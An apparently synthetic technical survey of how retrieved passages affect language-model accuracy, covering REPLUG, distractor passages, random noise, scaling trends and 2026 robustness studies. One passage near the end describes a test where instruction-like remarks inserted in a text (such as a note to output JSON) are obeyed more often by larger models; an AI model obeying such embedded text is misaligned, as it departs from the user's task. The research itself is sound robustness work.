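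Wang and colleagues report RETRO++ only on open-domain questions. A zero-shot run on HellaSwag would have helped to separate the effect of where the passage enters from the effect of training, because RETRO++ keeps RETRO's pretraining but puts the passage where GPT had it. A score near 70% would have suggested that the pretraining protects the model. If the score had been near 25%, the likely cause would have been either putting the passage and question in the same sequence or a fault in how the program scored prompts with a passage.

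### REPLUG: one run per passage

Shi, Min and colleagues (2024), in *REPLUG*, leave the model unchanged and keep each passage in front of the question, but never put two passages in the same prompt. With ten passages, the system runs the model ten times and averages the resulting probabilities for the next token:

p(y | x, D′) = Σ λ(d, x) · p(y | d ∘ x)

Here x is the prompt, D′ is the set of retrieved passages, y is a possible next token, and d ∘ x is the prompt with passage d in front. The sum runs over all the passages in D′. The weight λ comes from a softmax over s(d, x), the cosine similarity between the vectors of the passage and the prompt:

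λ(d, x) = e^(s(d, x)) / Σ e^(s(d′, x))

where the sum runs over every passage d′ in D′.

Suppose the system retrieves three passages for the question about Abraham Lincoln's birth, and the most similar is the one about Robert Todd. The figures are invented:

| Passage | Similarity | Weight | Probability of "February" | Probability of "August" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Todd Lincoln | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
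| Lincoln's childhood | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Lincoln's presidency | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.37 | 0.29 |

With only the top passage in the prompt, the model would start its answer with "August". Averaging all three runs changes this to "February", because the other two runs outweigh the first.

The weights hardly help. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so a difference of 0.2 changes a weight by a factor of only 1.22, and the result is close to a plain average. The formula also doesn't include a run without any passage to fall back on when all of them are bad. With a single passage, the weight is 1, and REPLUG is identical to the procedure that reduced GPT's accuracy to chance on HellaSwag.

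The results are still good. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and exact match on the other two tests. For the last column, Shi and colleagues also trained the search encoder to prefer passages that make the correct continuation more likely, again without changing the language model.

| Test | Model | No retrieval | REPLUG | REPLUG, trained search |
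|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Codex | 68.3 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-13B | 55.6 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Natural Questions | Codex | 40.6 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | LLaMA-13B | 29.0 | 36.1 | 37.2 |
| TriviaQA | Codex | 73.6 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-13B | 69.6 | 73.3 | 74.1 |

Most of the gain came without any training, even of the search encoder. But none of these tests was zero-shot. The prompts for MMLU contained 5 worked examples and those for the other two contained 16, and such examples show a base model what kind of answer should follow. REPLUG also made all eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models tested 3.4 to 6.7% better at predicting running text, a task that needs no examples.

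Separating the passages could protect an untrained model here, because they don't compete for attention and a distractor can spoil only its own run. If each passage on HellaSwag had favoured a different ending, averaging ten runs would have weakened those effects while keeping whatever the description contributed to all of them, but it couldn't have restored the description's influence if every run had lost it. Averaging also can't make up for irrelevant passages. When Shi and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random ones, GPT-3 Curie's predictions got worse.

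## Which passages and tasks bring gains and which bring losses

Retrieved passages often help language models that weren't trained to use them. The models predict text better and answer more factual questions correctly when a passage contains words or facts they need. Most losses come from passages that resemble the question but lack the answer.

### Gains in predicting text

The standard measure of how well a model predicts a text is perplexity. For a text of N words,

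perplexity = exp(−(log P(w₁) + log P(w₂) + … + log P(w_N)) / N)

where each word's probability depends on everything before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

Wang and McAllester (2020), in *On-The-Fly Information Retrieval Augmentation for Language Models*, tested three sizes of GPT-2 on New York Times articles. They used each article's first sentence to search for a report published by another news source in the previous two weeks, filtering out near-duplicates. They then inserted the report after that sentence and measured how well the model predicted the whole article. With no further training, perplexity fell from 35.2 to 29.3 in the smallest model, from 22.8 to 19.8 in the middle one and from 19.9 to 17.4 in the largest.

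Irrelevant text made almost no difference. Inserting a news report into Wikipedia articles raised the smallest GPT-2's perplexity on those articles only from 25.4 to 25.7.

Ram and colleagues placed a retrieved passage before the text and replaced it after every four tokens the model predicted, using the last 32 tokens as a BM25 query and taking the top result. On a set of Wikipedia articles, this lowered the perplexity of the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 from 26.3 to 21.5, slightly below the 22.0 that the next larger GPT-2, with 762 million parameters, scored without passages. GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia, and the researchers had removed the test articles from the searchable collection. Perplexity fell for all four sizes of GPT-2 on all five collections they tried, which included news, scientific papers and legal texts.

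Perplexity also depended on which passage was chosen. In one variant, the language model chose the passage from BM25's top 16 that best helped it predict the last few tokens it had already read. This lowered the 345M model's perplexity to 20.8. Using a separate model trained to choose the passage lowered it to 19.7, slightly better than a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 without passages.

The HellaSwag experiment used less favourable retrieval settings. It used BERT to find passages, but Ram and colleagues got better results from BM25 than from any of the three vector searches they tried, including one based on BERT. They also found that searching every 64 tokens, as RETRO does, gave much worse predictions than searching every four, and each HellaSwag item had only one passage for the whole ending. These differences could make the passages less useful, but they don't explain why a passage would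 do so much harm.

### Why better prediction can go with worse choices

Perplexity depends only on the probability the model gives to the text that actually comes next, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on whether the model gives the correct ending a higher probability than the wrong ones.

The fall from 26.3 to 21.5 means each word became about 1.22 times as probable on average. This adds 0.20 per word to the log-probability, or 2.0 for a ten-word ending. But a wrong ending can gain even more, as the towel ending did with the bathroom passage. The model may then choose the wrong ending even though the right one has also become more probable.

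Retrieved passages can help on some tasks and hurt on others because they mostly help with certain words. In a preliminary analysis, Wang and McAllester found that most of the improvement came from content words, such as names and nouns. Two news reports on the same event share many of these words, so a model that scores words from the passage higher will usually be right. In HellaSwag, a wrong ending can share words with the passage as easily as the right one.

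The perplexity results therefore don't contradict the HellaSwag scores. They do make it less likely that a passage at the front always stops a model not trained to use retrieved passages from making sense of what follows, since perplexity should then have risen sharply.

### Gains on factual questions

Ram and colleagues also tested three LLaMA base models on open questions, with no worked examples and no further training. They added the top two Wikipedia passages from a vector search. The table gives exact-match scores in percent.

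| Model | Natural Questions, no passages | Natural Questions, two passages | TriviaQA, no passages | TriviaQA, two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.3 | 28.0 | 47.5 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 12.0 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 13.7 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 62.7 |

These models, like the GPT models in the HellaSwag experiment, are untuned base models tested zero-shot with text before the question, but every score went up. One difference is that the passages often contained the answer. Another is that the passages were followed by the line "Based on these texts, answer these questions:", which marks where they end and explains what they are for.

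Some of the gain probably has little to do with new facts. In the REPLUG tests, LLaMA-13B scored 29.0% on Natural Questions without retrieval when the prompt contained 16 worked examples, compared with 12.0% zero-shot here. The model evidently contained the information to answer many more questions than it did zero-shot, but didn't give those answers in a form that counted. Retrieval added 19 points zero-shot but only 7 with the worked examples. Like the examples, the passages may have prompted the model to reply with a short name or date. The two studies used different prompts and search systems, so this comparison is rough.

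### Rare and popular subjects

When a model already knows the answer, a retrieved passage can add little and can still mislead it. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, studied this with PopQA, 14,000 questions such as who directed a film or what city a person was born in. They measured each subject's popularity by monthly views of its Wikipedia page, and tested ten models with and without the top retrieved paragraph.

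Retrieval helped most on rare subjects. GPT-3 davinci-003, the strongest model tested, correctly answered 19% of questions about the 4,000 least popular subjects without retrieval. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, did better when given a retrieved paragraph. On the most popular subjects, GPT-3 did about as well or better without retrieval.

Over all the questions, adding a paragraph from a vector search called Contriever corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and spoiled 10%, a net gain of 7 points. Mallen and colleagues also report how often the paragraph contained a correct answer in each group. Combining these figures shows what happened with each kind of paragraph:

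| Retrieved paragraph | Share of questions | Right without it | Right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 42% | 51% | 84% |
| Doesn't contain the answer | 58% | 22% | 10% |

Paragraphs without the answer halved GPT-3's accuracy on the questions where they appeared. Retrieval still improved accuracy overall because paragraphs with the answer helped so much. It would do net harm on a task where the search almost never finds the answer, and HellaSwag is close to such a task.

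That comparison is limited because GPT-3 davinci-003 had instruction tuning, which the GPT models in the HellaSwag experiment lacked. Mallen and colleagues also leave open whether their findings apply to common sense. Even in the second row, GPT-3 kept about a third of its correct answers and gained a few new ones, whereas the largest GPT did no better than guessing on HellaSwag.

Their remedy, Adaptive Retrieval, is a simple rule:

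1. Sort the questions by type, such as directors or birthplaces.
2. For each type, use a set of practice questions to find the level of popularity below which retrieval gives more right answers.
3. Retrieve a paragraph only when the subject's popularity is below that level.

The best version reached 46.5%, against 41.2% for the best method that treated every question the same way. For popular subjects, it had GPT-3 write its own background paragraph before answering, so not all of the gain comes from skipping harmful searches. A perfect rule for choosing between GPT-3 alone and GPT-3 with Contriever would score 51%, since both failed on the other 49%.

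Applying the rule requires knowing the question's type and how popular its subject is. Both are easy to determine in PopQA, where every question comes from a template and a database entry, but harder to determine for ordinary questions. Popularity is also only a stand-in for whether the model can answer correctly without retrieved passages.

### Related passages and random ones

Passages without the answer differ in how much harm they do. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) used Natural Questions to compare related passages, which were top search results that lacked the answer, with random passages from anywhere in Wikipedia. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion. They told the models to extract a short answer from the passages, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it.

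In the first set of tests, the prompt always included a passage with the answer. The table shows Llama 2's accuracy when that passage came after the added passages, directly before the question.

| Added passages | Related, without the answer | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% |

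A single related passage lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, and the first few related passages caused most of the drop. One random passage lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, but accuracy recovered as the researchers added more random passages, and at one point it rose 2.2 points above its starting level.

In one of their examples, the question is who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. According to the answer passage, Solo won it from Lando Calrissian. The model answered "Han Solo" when it had only this passage or when two related passages came first. When random passages came first instead, including one about a novelist and one about versions of Android, it answered "Lando Calrissian".

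Among the other models, putting random passages first raised MPT's accuracy from 21.5% to as much as 29.3% and Phi-2's from 44.4% to at most 46.1%, but lowered Falcon's by 2.4 to 6.3 points. The position of the random passages also mattered. Llama 2 scored 55.9% when 18 of them came first, but 34.7% when they stood between the answer passage and the question.

The baseline for these losses is a prompt that contains only the answer passage. Without any passages, the four models answered between 5% and 12% of the questions correctly. Nearly every combination scored higher than that, even with many related passages in the prompt. The exception was MPT with eight related passages around the answer, which scored 10.0%, against 12.1% without passages. So the related passages mostly took away only part of the answer passage's benefit.

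### Does random text really help?

Cuconasu and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which the prompt might not contain the answer. With the top four search results, Llama 2 scored 18.7%. Adding 15 random Wikipedia passages in front of them raised the score to 25.3%. Reddit posts raised it to 27.9% and strings of random words to 26.3%, so the gain can't have come from the content of the added text.

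The benefit depended on the amount of added text. With one search result, Llama 2 scored 16.2%. Adding one random Wikipedia passage lowered this to 13.1%, and only 15 or more passages raised accuracy clearly above the starting point, to about 20%. Falcon, tested with Reddit posts, never gained more than 1.8 points.

The researchers have only a tentative explanation. They found that random passages tripled the entropy of the model's attention, meaning that it was spread more evenly. Earlier work had linked very concentrated attention to poor output. If the explanation is right, spreading attention can sometimes help, contrary to what attention dilution alone would predict. But random text changes much else in the prompt, and they didn't test whether spreading attention by other means has the same effect.

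Before random text was added, Llama 2 failed on 44% of questions and MPT on 79%, even though the answer was in the prompt. Newer models that Amiraz and colleagues tested on questions from the same dataset got 78 to 84% right with only the answer passage. Random text may therefore have corrected a weakness particular to the older models and their prompts, such as a tendency to reply "NO-RES" too readily. That would explain the gains without assuming that noise is useful in general.

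Other evidence is also mixed. Gao and colleagues found that removing random passages from very long prompts improved accuracy. Random passages also worsened GPT-3 Curie's predictions in the REPLUG tests. Amiraz and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *The Power of Noise*, later described its finding more cautiously, saying that random passages do not degrade the answers. Even this is too general, because Llama 2 lost 7.8 points when given a single random passage.

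The finding that related passages do more harm than random ones is better supported. It held for Llama 2 at every number of added passages in the table, and it fits the attention measurements, in which hard distractors competed with the answer for attention far more strongly than filler did.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz and colleagues turned distraction into a score. They give a model a question q and a passage p that doesn't contain the answer, and instruct it to answer from the passage or else reply "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect is

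DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.3, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.7. The score takes little computation because the model doesn't have to write an answer. Before scoring, an automatic check removes any passage that states or implies the right answer.

They called a passage hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if it scored below 0.2. They added one passage of each kind to prompts that already contained the answer, and averaged accuracy over both orders of the two passages. The table shows the results on Natural Questions for four of their seven instruction-tuned models.

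| Model | Answer passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |

Across all seven models, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points and a weak one by 0.5 to 5.4. Amiraz and colleagues expect more errors when no passage contains the answer, because the model then has only what it learned in training to counter the distractor.

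To find out which passages distract most, they compared search results with passages that another language model wrote to be distracting. The written passages were of four types: they discussed a related topic, described a hypothetical situation, denied a wrong answer, or gave a wrong answer as uncertain. When a second model re-sorted the search results by relevance, the highest-ranked result without the answer was the most distracting passage for Llama-3.1-8B, or tied for it, on 52% of questions. Passages on a related topic, such as the text on Robert Todd Lincoln, were the most distracting on only 12%.

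A better search system finds the answer more often, but when it fails, the passages it returns are more misleading. Passages near the top of the results had a higher distracting effect, and re-sorting the results raised it further among the top few. Cuconasu and colleagues saw something similar with a search system trained to reject near misses. One related passage from that system lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 40.7%, compared with 42.8% for one from their usual system.

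The same passages also tended to distract different models. The rank correlation between any two models' scores was between 0.47 and 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. But a single passage could affect two models very differently. One passage called it a popular misconception that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon answered with that film even though the correct one, *Honeysuckle Rose*, was named elsewhere in the prompt.

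The score wrongly counts a model as distracted when it ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this affects all passages for a given question about equally, so the score can still rank them. This argument is weaker for their fixed limits of 0.8 and 0.2, which they use to compare passages across questions. The score also requires a model that follows the instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE", so it wouldn't mean much for the base models in the HellaSwag experiment.

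### Accurate passages on laboratory safety

Even correct passages from good sources can lower accuracy. In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a laboratory safety test in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a blog post on Rogue Scholar, reports that when they added retrieval from official guidance by the US workplace safety agency OSHA and the World Health Organization, accuracy dropped noticeably in most of the models, including some strong ones.

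Zhou and colleagues suggest that even correct passages can distract a model from small but important details in the question. The hazard in a scenario might be an open container next to a hot plate, for example, while the retrieved text gives general rules for storing solvents. The text would be true but wouldn't identify the hazard.

The blog post describes no test of this explanation, such as adding neutral text of the same length or a passage known to contain the answer. According to the post, some of the models were already out of date when the study appeared. Some may have been trained on search results, so this case doesn't show what happens in models without such training. The case does suggest that choosing a trustworthy collection isn't enough to prevent harm.

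### Effects by task and passage

The table lists the direction of each effect. The baseline is the prompt with no added text, except in the two rows where the prompt already contains the answer.

| Task | Added text | Effect on results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting news articles | Recent report found by search | Better | Wang and McAllester |
| Predicting Wikipedia articles | Unrelated news report | Almost none | Wang and McAllester |
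| Predicting Wikipedia articles | Passage replaced every four tokens | Better | Ram and colleagues |
| Open questions, zero-shot | Top two search results | Better | Ram and colleagues |
| Questions on rare subjects | Top search result | Better | Mallen and colleagues |
| Questions on popular subjects | Top search result | None or worse | Mallen and colleagues |
| Questions with the answer in the prompt | Related passages without the answer | Usually worse | Cuconasu and colleagues |
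| Questions with the answer in the prompt | Random passages | Better or worse, depending on model, number and position | Cuconasu and colleagues |
| Laboratory safety | Official safety guidance | Worse in most models | *Contextual Distraction* |
| Choosing HellaSwag endings | One 64-token fragment | Down to chance | Wang and colleagues |

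## How the harm changes with model size

On HellaSwag, prepending a passage lowered the smallest GPT model's accuracy by 7 percentage points and the largest model's by 48, but both ended up at chance. The largest model's accuracy fell further only because it started higher. These scores therefore don't show whether size makes a model easier or harder to distract, since distraction wouldn't be expected to push accuracy below chance.

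Other experiments measure the harm before accuracy falls to that floor. Larger base models are less influenced by false statements but more influenced by random words. Among small instruction-tuned models, the larger ones lose a smaller share of the answers they get right without retrieved passages. But they start with more correct answers, so they can still lose more in total.

### Opposite trends for false statements and random words

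In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured contextual entrainment, the rise in a word's logit after the word appears in the prompt. They tested seven base models from the Cerebras-GPT family, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, using the same four kinds of added text as Niu and colleagues. Before "The capital of Germany is", the prompt might contain a false statement (that the capital is Munich), a related fact (that France's capital is Paris), an irrelevant fact (that dolphins are mammals) or just the word "Telescope".

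They fitted a power law to the results for each kind of text:

E(N) = a · N^b

Here N is the number of parameters, E(N) is the average rise in the distracting word's logit, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the rise by 10^b, so the rise shrinks with model size if b is negative and grows if b is positive.

| Added text | Exponent b | Effect of ten times the size | Rise at 111M | Rise at 13B |
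|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | −0.330 | × 0.47 | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related fact | −0.135 | × 0.73 | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant fact | +0.091 | × 1.23 | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random word | +0.217 | × 1.65 | 0.82 | 1.97 |

Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models copy patterns from the prompt more readily but are also better at rejecting text that conflicts with what they learned in training. This second tendency can limit the effect of the claim about Munich, which contradicts the model's training. It doesn't help with "Telescope", which contradicts nothing, so only the copying remains. This is an interpretation of the trends, since the researchers didn't look inside the models.

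The power law is also smoother than the data. The pull of false statements fell to 2.46 at 2.7 billion parameters, then rose slightly to 2.77 at 6.7 billion. The pull of random words barely changed between 6.7 and 13 billion. Extending either curve to much larger models would be risky.

The four exponents had the same signs in a second family, Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They were −0.258 for false statements, −0.089 for related facts, +0.078 for irrelevant facts and +0.156 for random words. Pythia is a better test of the effect of size because its developers trained every model on the same text in the same order, whereas the larger Cerebras-GPT models also saw more text.

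### What the two trends mean for a noisy passage

Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from relevant passages but are also more susceptible to noise. Their measurements suggest that the extra susceptibility rarely matters. An answer changes only when another word's logit exceeds the right word's, so the right answer's lead is more informative than the rise in the distracting word's logit. This table shows the lead in logits before and after the researchers added the text.

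| Added text | 111M, before | 111M, after | 13B, before | 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 0.97 | −5.53 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| Related fact | 1.62 | −4.09 | 4.93 | 4.37 |
| Irrelevant fact | 6.30 | 3.33 | 10.40 | 5.96 |
| Random word | 6.27 | 5.54 | 10.42 | 8.24 |

A random word reduces the largest model's lead by 2.18 and the smallest model's by only 0.73. The largest model again loses more because it started with a larger lead, but here it stays ahead of the smallest. Its remaining lead of 8.24 makes "Berlin" about 3,800 times as probable as "Telescope", compared with about 250 times in the smallest model.

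Related facts harm small models much more than large ones. After the sentence about France, the 111-million-parameter model scored the distracting word about 4 logits higher than the right one on average. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the right answer kept almost all of its lead.

Search systems look for text that resembles the question, so the words in a retrieved passage that could mislead a model are mostly related to the question, like the birth date of Robert Todd Lincoln. These results suggest that larger base models should resist such words better. The passage will also contain many arbitrary words, which influence larger models more, but on an open question those words start with too little probability to become the answer. They could matter more when the candidate answers have similar probabilities, as some HellaSwag endings do.

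On HellaSwag, the passage wiped out the Cerebras-GPT models' whole lead over guessing at every size, which fits neither trend. These models cover about the same range of sizes as the GPT models that Wang and colleagues tested. If related text had caused the collapse, the largest model should have kept more of its lead than the smallest. If arbitrary words had caused it, the smallest model should have been the least affected.

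The comparison is loose because Kukreja and colleagues added a word or a short sentence and tracked a single distracting word. A 64-token passage may do harm in other ways, such as weakening the question's support for the right answer.

### Known and unknown questions

Retrieval corrects some answers and spoils others, and a drop in accuracy is the net result. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Sanchit Pandey separated the two effects by first asking each model every question without passages. Questions the model answered correctly were labeled "known" for that model, and the rest "unknown".

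The study covers five instruction-tuned models: SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. It uses 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from more than one article. The searchable collection held 500,000 passages of 100 words each, only about 2% of English Wikipedia.

Pandey compared two retrieval conditions. In the "noisy" condition, the passages came from an ordinary vector search, whose top five results contained the answer for 28% of the Natural Questions items and 21% of the HotpotQA items. In the oracle condition, a passage containing the answer came first. The collection had such a passage for 756 of the 1,000 questions, and the main results cover only those questions. Pandey tested Llama only in a smaller experiment.

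| Result on the 756 questions | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers lost with noisy passages | 64.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| Known answers lost with oracle passages | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% |
| Unknown questions answered with noisy passages | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown questions answered with oracle passages | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |

The larger Qwen models did better in every row, though the improvement from 3 to 7 billion parameters was small. The 360-million-parameter model lost every known answer and gained none, but it had known only 11.

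The most surprising row is the one for known answers and oracle passages, where the 7B model failed 41.6% of the questions it could answer unaided once a passage containing the answer was placed in front. Oracle passages still did less harm than noisy ones at all three sizes, by 7 to 10 points. Because that difference wasn't statistically significant at 1.5B or 3B, Pandey concludes that in models below 7B the mere presence of a passage does the damage, whatever its quality. This goes too far, since oracle passages did less harm at every size and the tests at the smaller sizes rested on few questions, so they may have been too small to detect the difference.

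### The net effect at 7 billion parameters

Whether retrieval pays off depends on how many questions fall on each list:

net change = (share unknown × gain on unknown) − (share known × loss on known)

Pandey puts the 7B model's share of known questions at 18.5%. With noisy passages,

(0.815 × 8.0) − (0.185 × 51.2) = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 percentage points.

With oracle passages,

(0.815 × 14.6) − (0.185 × 41.6) = 11.9 − 7.7 = +4.2 points.

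So retrieving a passage with the answer for every single question would have raised this model's accuracy by only about 4 points.

The true balance was probably worse. The share of 18.5% appears to come from all 1,000 questions, while the gains and losses come from the 756 with an oracle passage. The published percentages and their margins of error imply that the 7B model knew 166 of those 756 questions, or 22.0%. Counting answers directly then gives these totals:

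| 7B model, 756 questions | Known, still right | Unknown, now right | Total right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 166 | 0 | 166 | 22.0% |
| Noisy passages | 81 | 47 | 128 | 16.9% |
| Oracle passages | 97 | 86 | 183 | 24.2% |

For the 7B model, the net change is −5.0 points with noisy passages and +2.2 with oracle ones. The same calculation for noisy passages gives −3.2 points at 1.5B and −3.7 at 3B. By this count, the 1.5B model lost 55 known answers, the 3B model 67 and the 7B model 85. The larger models lost a smaller share of their known answers but a larger number, because they knew more.

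### Permission to ignore the passage

Telling the 3B model that it needn't use the passages didn't restore its accuracy. Pandey compared three prompts, and the model scored 12.0% when told to answer from the passages, 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped, and 9.0% when they were simply added as reference material. Without passages, it scored 19.5%.

Permission to ignore the passages made no difference even when they didn't contain the answer. On those questions, accuracy was 3.8% (5 correct answers) under all three prompts, compared with 10.0% (13 correct answers) without passages. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the model could act on the permission.

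### How much of the loss is distraction?

Several features of the study could exaggerate the damage. One is that the Qwen and SmolLM2 models stored each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which saves memory but somewhat reduces quality. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B ran at 16 bits and its accuracy on 200 questions still fell from 24.0% to between 16.5% and 17.5%, depending on the search method.

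Strict scoring is a bigger concern. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, the 3B model answered that, according to the context, construction took place between 1887 and 1889. Exact match marked this wrong because the reference answer was "1889". Some "lost" answers may also have been correct but longer than the reference. If partial and wordy answers count, the 7B model's score on unknown questions with oracle passages rises from 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey gives no such correction for the known questions.

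The oracle passages are also less helpful than their name suggests, because Pandey chose them by searching for the text of the answer. A passage could mention Denmark without saying that the Jutland Peninsula is there. Removing the 15% of oracle passages that scored lowest for relevance changed accuracy by at most one point, but a passage can score well and still not state the needed fact.

Another problem is that a question counted as known if the model got it right under one particular prompt, and a model's answers vary somewhat with the prompt's wording. Because accuracy starts at 100% on the known questions and zero on the unknown ones, rewording the prompt without adding a passage would also lose some known answers and gain some unknown ones. The study doesn't include a second prompt without passages, which would have shown how many. The net change doesn't have this problem, because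 chance gains and losses both count towards it.

Some of the lost answers may be refusals. Among the 7B model's failures with oracle passages, 24% were replies such as "I cannot determine" the answer from the context. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model given three true but off-topic passages declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though it could answer many of the questions without passages. The study attributes this to its set-up, which restricted the model to the supplied text. Accuracy in these runs would be zero, although the model gave no wrong answers, because accuracy counts only correct answers.

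Results from other studies also suggest that Pandey's set-up lowered the scores. With oracle passages, the 3B model got about 20% of the 756 questions right. Amiraz and colleagues reported 80.9% for Qwen-2.5-3B on Natural Questions when the only passage in the prompt contained the answer. Their scoring was looser, and their questions were easier on average because none came from HotpotQA. Even so, such a large gap makes it hard to believe that small models can't read a passage. Ram and colleagues, who retrieved from all of Wikipedia, found that adding two retrieved passages raised the exact-match score of the untuned LLaMA-7B.

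### Eleven models with few losses

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reached a far more reassuring conclusion in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025). They tested 11 models on 1,500 questions. Four were Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the others included Mistral-Large (123 billion), GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts held 5 to 100 documents from all of Wikipedia, in three orders. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct, so a wordy answer could count as right.

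They defined three measures of robustness. The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval was at least as good as the answer without it. The other two measure whether answers stayed as good as the number of documents grew and whether they stayed the same when the documents were reordered. Every model scored above 80% on all three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

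These figures conflict less with Pandey's than they seem to. The no-degradation rate counts a question as a success even if the model gets it wrong both with and without retrieval. Pandey's 7B model lost 85 correct answers out of 756 questions with noisy passages, so its no-degradation rate would be 89%. A model can lose half of its correct answers and still score well if it answered few questions correctly without retrieval.

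The same property makes larger models look worse. By this measure, Pandey's 1.5B, 3B and 7B models would score 93%, 91% and 89%, even though the larger models lost a smaller share of the answers they knew. Cao and colleagues found no consistent trend with size across the three measures, but larger models tended to have lower no-degradation rates. They give the same reason, that a model which answers more questions correctly unaided has more answers that retrieval can spoil. Mistral-Large lost about 14% of all questions this way and did worse with retrieval than without it.

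The two studies disagree about whether small models gain overall from retrieval. Nearly all the open models that Cao and colleagues tested, including those with 1 and 3 billion parameters, could do better with it. Their collection was about fifty times as complete as Pandey's and their scoring was more lenient, which probably explains much of the difference.

Cao and colleagues also found a prompt that worked better than telling the model it could ignore the passages. They had the model answer without documents, then put this draft answer into the prompt with the retrieved text. This consistently increased robustness but limited how much the model could gain from retrieval. Asking the model to pick out the relevant documents first didn't help.

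### Where larger models lose more

In some tests, retrieval lowers larger models' scores more, even when the added text is accurate. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that adds three passages from clinical guidelines to each question. Another model graded the answers on a checklist written by doctors. Without retrieval, scores were about 0.05 at 4 billion parameters and 0.26 at around 30 billion. Retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 with a 33-billion one. The larger model had probably already learned most of the useful information in the guidelines, so the passages had little to add and could still cause it to leave out parts of a good answer. Even with retrieval, its score would have remained well above the small model's.

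Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, describe a harm that seems to get worse as models become more capable. They gave models a task, such as translating a text, and inserted into the text three stray remarks that looked like instructions, such as a note to output the result as JSON. A model passed only if it completed the task and obeyed none of the remarks. In the Qwen3 family, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the pass rate fell from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion.

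The researchers' explanation is that larger models look for hidden intentions in the text and treat the remarks as requests. This matters for retrieval because web pages and office documents contain many such remarks. The explanation doesn't account for the HellaSwag result, because those base models weren't trained to follow instructions.

### Newer and larger models

Studies from the second half of 2026 have mostly tested false passages rather than irrelevant ones. In *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026), models answered 700 four-choice MMLU questions with five retrieved documents before each question. The table compares accuracy without documents to accuracy with documents that gave a wrong answer.

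| Model | No documents | Documents with a wrong answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 74.7% | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 52.2% | −34.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 50.4% | −26.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 29.9% | −53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 27.2% | −15.1 |

Llama lost far fewer points than Qwen, a model four times its size, but it started much closer to the 25% that guessing would give. Qwen and Opus had similar scores without documents but were 45 points apart with false ones, so what a model knows doesn't determine how much false documents lower its accuracy. The effect of size can't be tested by comparing Qwen and Opus, because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models.

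Yang and colleagues also added off-topic sentences to correct documents. This lowered accuracy by at most 5 points on average, so they infer that off-topic content is easier to ignore than false claims. But those documents still contained the right answer, so the test doesn't show what happens when all the retrieved text is useless.

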